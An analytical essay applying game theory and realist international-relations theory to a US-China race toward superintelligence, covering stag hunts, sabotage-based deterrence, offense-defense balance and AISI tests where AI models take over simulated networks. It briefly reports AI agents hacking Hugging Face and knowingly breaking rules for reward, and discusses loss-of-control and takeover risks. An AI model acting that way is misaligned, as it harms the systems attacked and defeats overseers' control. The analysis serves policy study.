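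The danger of war is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They would expect more risk if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Their doubts weaken the case that rivals can cooperate, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to fight over it and may also see no reason to hold back from developing it.

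### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt in four tables

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. They start with the payoffs they think advocates of racing assume, then change one number at a time. The table shows their four versions in the notation used for Jervis's games.

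| Consideration added | CC: both hold back | DC: race alone | DD: both race | CD: hold back alone | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Tie between CC and DC |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

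They lower DD from 2 to 1 because a race would increase several largely independent risks. An AI with the wrong goals might take over, people might misuse an obedient AI, a rival might start a preventive war, a series of disruptions might overwhelm society, or people might gradually hand over power to machines. Learning how to make AI follow its designers' intentions would address only the risk of takeover. The others also call for laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to establish.

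Advocates of racing sometimes reply that researchers need more advanced systems to learn how to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much safety research aims to find out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if nobody can stop development. Racing also leaves less time for this research. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI.

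They then lower DC from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others. Its lead might be too small, or rivals might steal its models or sabotage its data centers. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. That is correct, strictly speaking, but racing still never leaves a state worse off. It ties with restraint if the rival holds back and beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races, so a state with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

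The game becomes a stag hunt only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise CC from 3 to 5. They raise it because cooperation and deterrence would both limit the dangers of AI, and cooperation might also lower the risk of war. This step is the most disputable because it changes what CC includes. In the first version, CC means only that neither state races. In the last, it includes the benefits of working agreements and joint safety research, and a critic may doubt that the rivals could ever reach such agreements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a stag hunt without this step, because a state racing alone can also lose control of its AI or see a small group misuse it. If those risks cut DC below 3, a state would prefer joint restraint even without further gains from cooperation.

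Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on the ranking of the outcomes, not the specific numbers. The last row gives a trust threshold of one third, but other numbers with the same ranking could put it almost anywhere between zero and one. Their tables can therefore show which game the rivals would be playing, but not how much they would have to trust each other.

### Whether a close race favors a truce

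In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which matched the performance of OpenAI's recent model o1. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the closer the rivals are in capability, the more each should want a truce. Many Americans instead concluded that their country had to race harder.

They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles away, may reasonably run. If both start ten miles away and can agree to cancel the race, canceling is the obvious choice, because each is more likely to lose than a runner with a large lead. Similarly, a state that fears permanent domination should give up some chance of winning to avoid that risk.

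Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that the AI race has no finish line and that each increase in a state's lead may be worth more than the last. For example, a 5 percent lead might bring 5 percent more of world output, while a 10 percent lead might bring 20 percent more. They accept that this would give a state already in front reason to race harder. But when rivals are level, the first increases bring the least gain, and each side can cancel the other's investment by matching it.

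In the footrace, two level rivals would both be better off canceling than running, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. But if one runner sits down, the other might still go for the $50 million, and being level does not remove that temptation. To deal with it, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would stay at the frontier and give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time. Each government would still worry that the other was racing in secret, but Goldstein and Salib think it would need to watch only work on the best models, which requires large and conspicuous facilities.

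Roussel and colleagues' model gives their conclusion some support. It measures the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas make a joint pause between evenly matched rivals stable once leaders put the harm at about 1.6 times the value of winning. When one state is far ahead, the threshold rises to about 4.2. The state ahead is content to pause, but the state behind has almost no chance of winning unless it cuts corners, so it will stop only if it fears catastrophe much more. Below 1.6, evenly matched rivals both race, and Roussel and colleagues say the temptation to sprint is greatest when rivals are nearly level.

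Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" and then use part of it to work on safety and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States may not win, so it cannot count on having a lead. The plan also requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then to accept American terms or be overthrown without intolerable losses. Finally, it requires an American government that would use the lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

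They add that both sides may be unsure who is ahead. Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI ability are imprecise, and one side may have secretly compromised the other's systems. Both might therefore enter a war expecting to win. This also makes the argument from closeness harder to act on, because evenly matched rivals may each believe they lead.

### A danger that does not depend on the rival

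For Jervis and Glaser, a state's weapons make it less safe mainly because of how other states react. Superintelligence could harm the state that built it even if no other government reacted. The closest parallel in Jervis is nuclear war between states that can both retaliate, but that harm occurs only if one of them attacks.

This adds a condition for cooperation that neither theorist listed, shared fear of the technology itself. The danger of racing alone lowers DC, and the danger of a joint race lowers DD. Both changes lower the trust threshold, even in Jervis's doubly dangerous world, where neither of his conditions holds.

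A shared danger can restrain greedy states too, because even a government that wants to dominate others does not want an AI that destroys it. But a greedy state values winning more than a security seeker does, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will prefer a joint pause. A state therefore still needs to know something about its rival's motives, though less than Glaser's theory requires.

One complication is that a catastrophe would not spare the state that held back, so the value of CD falls along with that of DC and DD. Advocates of racing can argue that if China is going to race anyway, the United States faces most of the danger whatever it does, and by racing can at least avoid Chinese domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they deny that any rival is. They argue that restraint by one state makes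 the other less likely to race, and when they wrote in 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way. Rendall and colleagues have since expressed the same doubt about a race to superintelligence.

The second complication is the game of Chicken that Jervis warned about. It would arise if leaders came to fear a joint race more than being dominated, but still believed that a state racing alone could keep control. Cooperation becomes safer only if leaders also fear racing alone.

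Some forms of help are also worthwhile between rivals that don't trust each other, because no state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore argue that a state that learns how to make AI safe should tell the others, as the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The state loses little by sharing, even if its rival keeps racing, unless the research also helps the rival build more capable AI.

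### If leaders doubt the danger

Nobody has measured these payoffs. Roussel and colleagues assumed a 15 percent risk of catastrophe based on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster. Political leaders would make the decision, and they may judge the risk differently. The next table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to two evenly matched rivals in a winner-take-all race.

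| Harm from catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely | Game | How sure a state must be that its rival will pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level of confidence is enough |
| 2 | Stag hunt | 79 percent |
| 4 | Stag hunt | 31 percent |
| 6 | Stag hunt | 13 percent |
| 10 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does | No confidence needed |

The risk of catastrophe is the same in every row, and only the leaders' view of how bad it would be changes. That change turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and then into a game where cooperation doesn't depend on trust. Leaders who doubted that they could lose control would face the prisoner's dilemma in the first row, or a game even less favorable to cooperation.

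Two other models show the same dependence. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68, before subtracting the expected loss from their accumulated risk. Mutual safety is better for both once that risk exceeds about 13 percent. Each player is still tempted to be unsafe in every round, so a danger can make restraint better for everyone without making anyone want to go first.

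Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a wider role for restraint in a model where two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Only racing is stable when this risk is low, only holding back is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. The firms can see and respond to each other's moves, and the threat of a future race can keep them from racing now. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But a leader in their model never shuts its rival out for good, so the model does not address the fear that one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

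Roussel and colleagues answer doubts about leaders' beliefs by arguing that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. Most of this evidence concerns researchers and the public, so it reveals little about how leaders in Washington or Beijing weigh catastrophe against victory. More recent events may matter more. Rendall and colleagues cite the reports on OpenAI's agents, which hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward.

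Leaders could also believe in the danger and race anyway. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote a 2025 strategy paper on superintelligence, warn that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they think falling behind is worse. Rendall and colleagues quote this warning and compare the attitude it describes to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman do not want their argument to depend on leaders thinking as Compton did. But in their example of a United States that does not trust China enough, concern for national survival alone is a reason to build superintelligence.

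### Shared danger without trust

In a stag hunt, a joint race remains a stable outcome even if both governments fear the technology. To cooperate, each must also believe that the other is afraid. An American president who fears losing control of a superintelligence, but thinks that Chinese leaders do not, should expect China to race. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences in belief out of their model and suggest them as a topic for later work.

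Katzke and Futerman reply that the rivals need far less certainty than critics suppose, because inspection only has to keep each side's confidence above the trust threshold. They expect trust to grow once an agreement has survived for a while. They do not expect promises to create enough trust, because no penalty for breaking one could outweigh a threat to national survival. Inspection shows each side what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. They think current methods could detect a superintelligence project, since it would need huge data centers, and that a lack of political will is the larger obstacle.

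Secrecy would undermine this reply. Fudenberg and Koh found that holding back becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Governments would face the same problem if they could see each other's data centers but not what was being trained inside them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence as another way to keep a rival from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states threaten to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, first by covert means and cyberattacks, and by force only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats could gain time, but they are unsure whether states should make them. If projects became hard to sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, and a state might launch one because it misjudged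 what a data center was doing. Better algorithms would eventually let developers work without huge data centers, leaving no obvious target. The threats also work only if each government already believes its rival sees advanced AI as dangerous enough to attack over. Deterrence can therefore make cheating riskier, but it relies on the same shared fear as cooperation does.

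## The case that AI rivals must compete

A government can agree that a race to superintelligence is dangerous and still conclude that holding back is more dangerous. Advocates of competition argue that a government can't know what its rival intends and might lose its independence by coming second. Some of them want an agreement eventually, but think a state should first get ahead or show that it can wreck its rival's projects.

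### Intentions that nobody can verify

Offensive realists start from the same anarchic world as Jervis and Glaser. Mearsheimer's *Can China Rise Peacefully?* bases his theory on five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every great power has some ability to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states put survival before every other goal, and they are reasonably good at choosing strategies to achieve it. He concludes that a state should fear a well-armed rival if there is even a small chance the rival is hostile. Because nobody will come if the state calls for help, which he calls the "9-1-1" problem, it should become as powerful as it can. The safest position is to dominate its own region and stop any other great power from dominating another.

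The argument depends most on the assumption that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions. Mearsheimer (2010), in *The Gathering Storm*, points out that governments can count a rival's weapons but cannot see into its leaders' minds, and leaders sometimes lie. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union meant to dominate Eurasia and whether imperial Germany was mainly to blame for the First World War. If they cannot settle those questions with decades of hindsight, a government will struggle to judge a current rival's intentions. Future intentions are even harder to judge, because nobody knows who will run a country's foreign policy in five or ten years. Mearsheimer calls this "radical uncertainty".

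Mearsheimer doubts that a state can get around the problem by buying defensive arms. He writes that delegates to the 1932 disarmament conference struggled to decide whether tanks and aircraft carriers were offensive. (Jervis draws the opposite lesson from the interwar conferences, since most delegates agreed about heavy tanks.) China's leaders call their naval strategy "Far Sea Defense", but Mearsheimer expects neighboring countries to see a formidable offensive fleet. He also thinks little could be learned from China's good behavior up to 2010, because China did not yet have the forces to behave badly.

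Mearsheimer applies the same reasoning to the United States. When he wrote, it had been at war for 14 of the 21 years since the Cold War ended, and every president in that time had promised to maintain American primacy. A Chinese analyst who judged American intentions from this record would conclude that the United States was dangerous. Mearsheimer thinks China and the United States are each right to be wary of the other, even if neither is malicious.

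An agreement to hold back on superintelligence would be especially exposed to this problem because it would have to outlast the leaders who signed it, while both countries kept their chips, data centers and researchers. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, an article in *International Security*, concludes that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior reliably reveals its intentions, and that competition is therefore likely to remain the norm.

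Mearsheimer thinks no state can dominate the whole world, because projecting power across oceans and ruling hostile populations are too hard. Superintelligence might also remove this limit by giving one state a decisive strategic advantage, which would overcome both obstacles. A state that reasoned as he does would then have more to gain from winning, and more to fear from losing, than any great power he studied.

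Defensive realists can accept that certainty is impossible, because a state needs only enough confidence to pass the trust threshold before it cooperates. A state that is 95 percent sure of its rival's restraint should compete only if mistaken trust would do it more than 19 times as much harm as mistaken suspicion. Mearsheimer can get a ratio that high because he ranks survival above everything else. Slenzok's *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* objects to this ranking, arguing that the whole theory rests on treating national survival as an absolute goal.

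But if a race could also destroy a state, as Katzke and Futerman argue, the ratio would fall. Uncertainty about the rival makes things worse, since a state that races may frighten a government that would otherwise have stopped racing.

That much is true whatever AI turns out to be like, but showing that restraint is the better gamble requires facts about AI. If a new Chinese or American leader broke an agreement, and the other side could notice and catch up before the breach mattered, then not knowing future intentions would do little harm. If a state could build a decisive lead from scratch in a few weeks, Mearsheimer would be right that trust in today's leaders is worth very little.

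### The prize for winning and the price of losing

American advocates of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb only had to show that the United States would not be safe if it came second, whether or not Stalin was greedy. They disagreed with their opponents about how wide a margin of safety the country had.

The margin is partly a matter of judgment. Two officials can agree on every fact about a rival's arsenal and still disagree about how much slightly more security is worth. Jervis expects leaders who think being exploited would be intolerable to react to even minimal threats. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, so nobody found out whether a Soviet lead would have been the catastrophe that the bomb's advocates predicted. The Soviet Union had a comparable weapon by 1955. In the years between, the United States could not dictate terms to Moscow, which is some evidence that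 the advocates overestimated the value of a lead.

American AI policy now rests on a similar estimate. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 held that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). The article objects that the United States and China are on different paths to AI leadership, so there is no single finish line. The administration's National Security Strategy says that AI "will decide the future of military power". CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* compares this claim with Vladimir Putin's 2017 warning that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

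Advocates of competition made the argument more bluntly in 2026. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, calls proposals for AI arms control "unwise and unlikely to succeed". These include trading American export controls for a safety treaty with China, and a pause that the AI company Anthropic had suggested that June. He gives several reasons:

- Software and training data are easy to hide or falsify, so reliable verification is nearly impossible.
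- Inspectors could spy on the systems they inspect, or learn how to attack them.
- Neither the United States nor China will accept limits on superintelligence while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and private companies pursue it too.

Ferguson does think the two powers could cooperate on narrower aims, such as preventing AI models from starting a war by accident. He discloses investments in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI startups. Those investments are a reason to want independent evidence for the claim about verification, on which most of his argument depends, though they don't refute him.

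The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China has consistently accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to stop its partners from enforcing them. If China treated an AI agreement the same way, the United States would be holding back alone, the worst outcome in either of Jervis's games. The institute traces the technology race to the two countries' opposed preferences about world order. In another paper, it complains that the AI Action Plan mentions China only twice, neither time showing concern about Beijing's political aims.

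Advocates of racing who only fear China are in a stag hunt and would rather stop if China verifiably stopped, but those who want the economic and military gains would keep racing anyway.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most detailed account of why the prize might be so large. It distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals, for example by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also cancel their nuclear deterrent, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defense that works. Superintelligence could produce either, because it would speed up every kind of military research at once.

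They also explain how a small lead could grow into a monopoly. Suppose a company builds an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, use this idea to answer critics who point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. A lead of a few months might be enough if the leader used it to start a recursion.

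The strongest reply is that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, as James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). To escape that threat, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. The first strike would have to find and hit submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A missile defense would not stop bombs that agents had smuggled into the country. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the US population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

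If Fearon is right, the state that comes second keeps its independence, so holding back alone is much less dangerous. He concludes that getting to AGI first doesn't justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He allows one exception, an AI that could control the minds of a rival's commanders or leaders, and he doesn't claim to have ruled it out. He adds that if AI had such powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

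The risk of losing control weakens the recursion argument. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people start a recursion at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". The process that could turn a short lead into a monopoly is therefore also the one most likely to leave nobody in charge. They want governments to keep the risk near three in a million, the chance Arthur Compton was prepared to accept that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A leader who did so would find winning alone unattractive. But it would still appeal to a leader who thought the danger small or expected to reach a decisive lead without a recursion.

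### Securing a lead and bargaining afterwards

Some advocates of competition think that a state must gain some advantage before its rival will negotiate seriously. The best-known version is Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then offer terms. But nobody could enforce the leader's promises once it had won, which is the usual reason for preventive war. Even if the rising state is sincere, it cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises later, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can.

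A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when an attack would be worthwhile. Suppose domination by the rival would do a state 100 units of harm, and an attack has an 80 percent chance of stopping the rival's project. If the attack means a war that does the attacking state 60 units of harm, it is worthwhile only when that state thinks the project is at least 75 percent likely to lead to domination otherwise. If a secret cyberattack would do the attacking state 4 units of harm, a 5 percent chance is enough. A government would therefore turn to sabotage on much weaker evidence than it would need for war. War with a nuclear-armed rival could be as harmful as domination, in which case starting one would never be worthwhile.

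Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of the temptation to attack a rival preventively. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States attacked neither country and came to live with both as nuclear powers, so the examples show reluctance as well as temptation.

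Hendrycks and colleagues reject racing to a monopoly because they take preventive attack seriously. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had proposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine this project as a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily find, and they expect that China would attack it rather than wait to take American orders. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the dangerous abilities it would ban. They think each side would continue in secret without verification and the threat of force.

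Hendrycks and colleagues propose an alternative, deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. Insiders or hackers could then covertly spoil a training run, and the state would openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply before using missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could shelter a data center well enough to protect it. Building a large one underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

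Hendrycks and Khoja defend the plan by arguing that no state can trust a rival with superintelligence. They say an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They think other states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, which would make a threat to sabotage it self-defense. They also argue that the threat could lead to cooperation, because governments won't rush to open their data centers to inspectors without a strong reason, and the risk of sabotage would give them one.

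This part of their case is closer to defensive realism than it looks. If each side could reliably stop the other's project, a state would gain less by racing alone and lose less by holding back alone. Both changes would make cooperation easier, as Jervis's list of ways to encourage it implies. The ability to disable a project would then serve some of the same purpose as nuclear retaliation in his theory.

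The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A nuclear power that can retaliate does not have to hurry, because its rival gains nothing by going first, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before the rival's project is finished, and it may not know when that will be. The closer the project seems to completion, the more dangerous it is to wait for better intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs push states towards early or mistaken attacks. They answer that racing creates this danger anyway and that MAIM reduces it through agreed steps of escalation, talks about what would provoke sabotage, and inspection.

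Their critics doubt that the threats would work:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that states enforce a moratorium by bombing rogue data centers if necessary. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that he was assuming governments could monitor dangerous progress and stop it in time. MAIM needs the same assumption.
- David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years.
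- Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can still slow a determined rival, force it to spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions.

Rehman's objection is hard to answer unless the penalty goes beyond losing the program. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for threats against other assets, but such threats bring back the danger of war. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea that a rival's superintelligence would open a window for a disarming attack as an example of hype about military AI.

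Threats of sabotage can also create a security dilemma. The TIME essay *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the plan, describes it as designed to "maintain strategic advantage" and urges the United States to expand its ability to launch cyberattacks. An official in Beijing could reasonably take that as a plan to keep China behind. The tools that can stop a bid for dominance can also cripple a project that a government started only because it feared falling behind.

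The defensive realist's warning that a lead can provoke an attack holds only if the rival sees the lead coming, believes it would be decisive and can do something about it. Jervis argues more generally that when any state becomes invulnerable by growing stronger than the others, they have few ways left to make it behave well, so they arm against it. A lead can therefore make the rival less willing to cooperate even if it never provokes an attack.

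### Does racing reveal greed?

Randall Schweller raised a different objection in the 1990s. He argued that if every state wanted only to be safe, no state would have reason to fear another, and the competition that defensive realists want to explain would never begin. Where states do compete, at least one of them must want more than security. Applied to AI, this argument would make a sprint towards superintelligence by China or the United States evidence that the sprinting country wants to dominate.

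Schweller is right that states would have no reason to compete for security if all of them sought only security and all of them knew it. Glaser replies that they often don't know it. Mearsheimer, who is not a defensive realist, also says in *Conversations in International Relations* that security competition can arise in a theory like his only if states can never be certain of one another's intentions. None of his five assumptions is that some states are greedy.

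How much a rival's racing reveals about its motives depends on how likely a security seeker would have been to race in the same position. Suppose an observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be greedy or to want only security, and that a greedy state would certainly race. The table shows what the observer should conclude after seeing the rival race.

| Chance that a security seeker would also race | Chance that a state seen racing is greedy |
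| --- | --- |
| 0 percent | 100 percent |
| 20 percent | 83 percent |
| 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 90 percent | 53 percent |
| 100 percent | 50 percent |

Schweller's conclusion holds fully only in the top row. In the bottom row, an observer cannot infer a state's motives from its decision to race. Which row fits AI depends on how leaders see the technology. If they think a lead would soon fade and a rival's superintelligence could not cancel their nuclear deterrent, a security seeker has little reason to race and looks suspicious if it does. If they think the winner will dominate everyone else, a frightened government would race as readily as an ambitious one.

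This makes it hard to combine the arguments for competing. An American who says that no prudent country could accept coming second in AI has explained why China might race even if it isn't greedy, and so cannot treat China's racing as strong evidence that it wants to dominate. Chinese officials who think losing would be intolerable face the same difficulty when they judge the United States.

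## Does AI favor attack or defense?

How suspicious a state should be of a rival that races to build AI depends partly on whether a state that came second could still protect itself. In Jervis's theory, that depends largely on whether AI makes it cheaper to attack or to defend.

### A ratio of costs

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, published by Glaser and Kaufmann in 1998, responded to critics who said that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. It defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces defending it. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the ratio is 3 and defense has a large advantage. If it needs only $500,000, the ratio is 0.5 and offense has the advantage. Glaser and Kaufmann treated the gain from striking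 first separately, so the ratio covers only Jervis's question about spending.

A more basic criticism is that technology rarely determines this ratio. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railroads, late nineteenth-century artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He concluded that a technology can occasionally favor attack or defense, but that leaders' perceptions of such a balance have "little effect on the likelihood of war". He later expanded the argument into a book, *War and the Engineers*. According to Damon Coletta's review, Lieber found that armies used the mobility of railroads and tanks for defense as well as attack, and that they also found ways around firepower.

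Coletta objects that Lieber separates weapons from the way armies organize to use them. Lieber assumes that powerful militaries quickly learn to use new equipment well, but Germany spent the years between the world wars reorganizing its army and experimenting before its tanks broke through in 1940. Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) likewise counts geography and human factors, as well as technology, as part of the offense-defense balance.

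Lieber's finding about war is mainly evidence against using the offense-defense balance to predict what governments will do, not against Glaser's advice about what they should do. Lieber's doubt that technology favors either side is a bigger problem for Glaser's argument. If Lieber is right, a test of an AI system can't show whether it helps attackers unless the test also includes defenders who are trying to win.

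An advantage for offense may not always make states worse off. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which states' welfare falls as offense gains the advantage, then rises again when the advantage becomes very large. Most of the worry about AI concerns the middle range, where attacking is tempting and rivals still arm heavily.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

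In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the ratio of attacking to defending investment needed for a successful attack often changes as spending grows. If the ratio were fixed, an attacker that needed $3 million to beat $1 million of defenses would need $6 million to beat $2 million. But a wall along half a border achieves little because an attacker can go around it, so doubling the money to close the gap far more than doubles the protection. France stopped its Maginot Line short of the Belgian frontier, apparently largely because of cost, and Germany's 1940 plan exploited the gap.

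They make the point more exactly with a model of software flaws. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender puts in effort *D*, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random. The defender repairs what it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that the defender missed:

**usable flaws = min(*N*, *A*) × [*N* − min(*N*, *D*)] / *N***

The table applies this formula to a system with ten flaws. The last column is the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, as in Glaser and Kaufmann's definition. A ratio below 1 favors offense.

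| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker spends the same | Effort the attacker needs for one usable flaw | Cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible | None |

When both sides spend little, they tend to find different flaws, so extra spending on both sides gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. As spending rises past the middle of the table, the defender has already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

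The same thing happens in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion. Suppose that an attacker can strike at any of ten points on a front, that each point has room for one unit of force, and that the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it meets. With two units on each side, the defender can put only 0.2 units at each point. The attacker fills two points, loses 0.4 units at each, and gets 1.2 units through. With five units on each side, the defender has 0.5 units at each point and nothing gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Normandy landings. Allied deception made the Germans spread their troops along the coast before the landings. With much larger armies on both sides, the Germans could more comfortably have defended every site they thought plausible.

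AI works like extra investment. It lets each side find more software flaws and, with robotics, field more weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding "ambiguous". More effort might help attackers at first, but highly optimized tools may also tend to find the same flaws, and an attacker gains nothing from a flaw the defender has already repaired. In the long run, defenders would clearly benefit if they could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

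Under this formula, the outcome also depends heavily on who gets a new tool first. If the attacker's effort is 8 and the defender's is 2, the attacker ends up with 6.4 usable flaws, compared with 0.4 if the efforts are reversed. That sixteenfold difference is far larger than any change in the table from both sides advancing together.

### What the cyber tests measured

The best recent evidence on attack comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds simulated company networks and has models try to take them over without human help. Taking over one network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The harder Zero Energy network has stronger protection, and AISI did not plant a way in.

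| Simulated network | Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | December | None |
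| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | December | 12 of 12 |

The December figures come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the exact counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of only about 80 percent could plausibly succeed in twelve out of twelve attempts, but chance can't explain the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol.

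Attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

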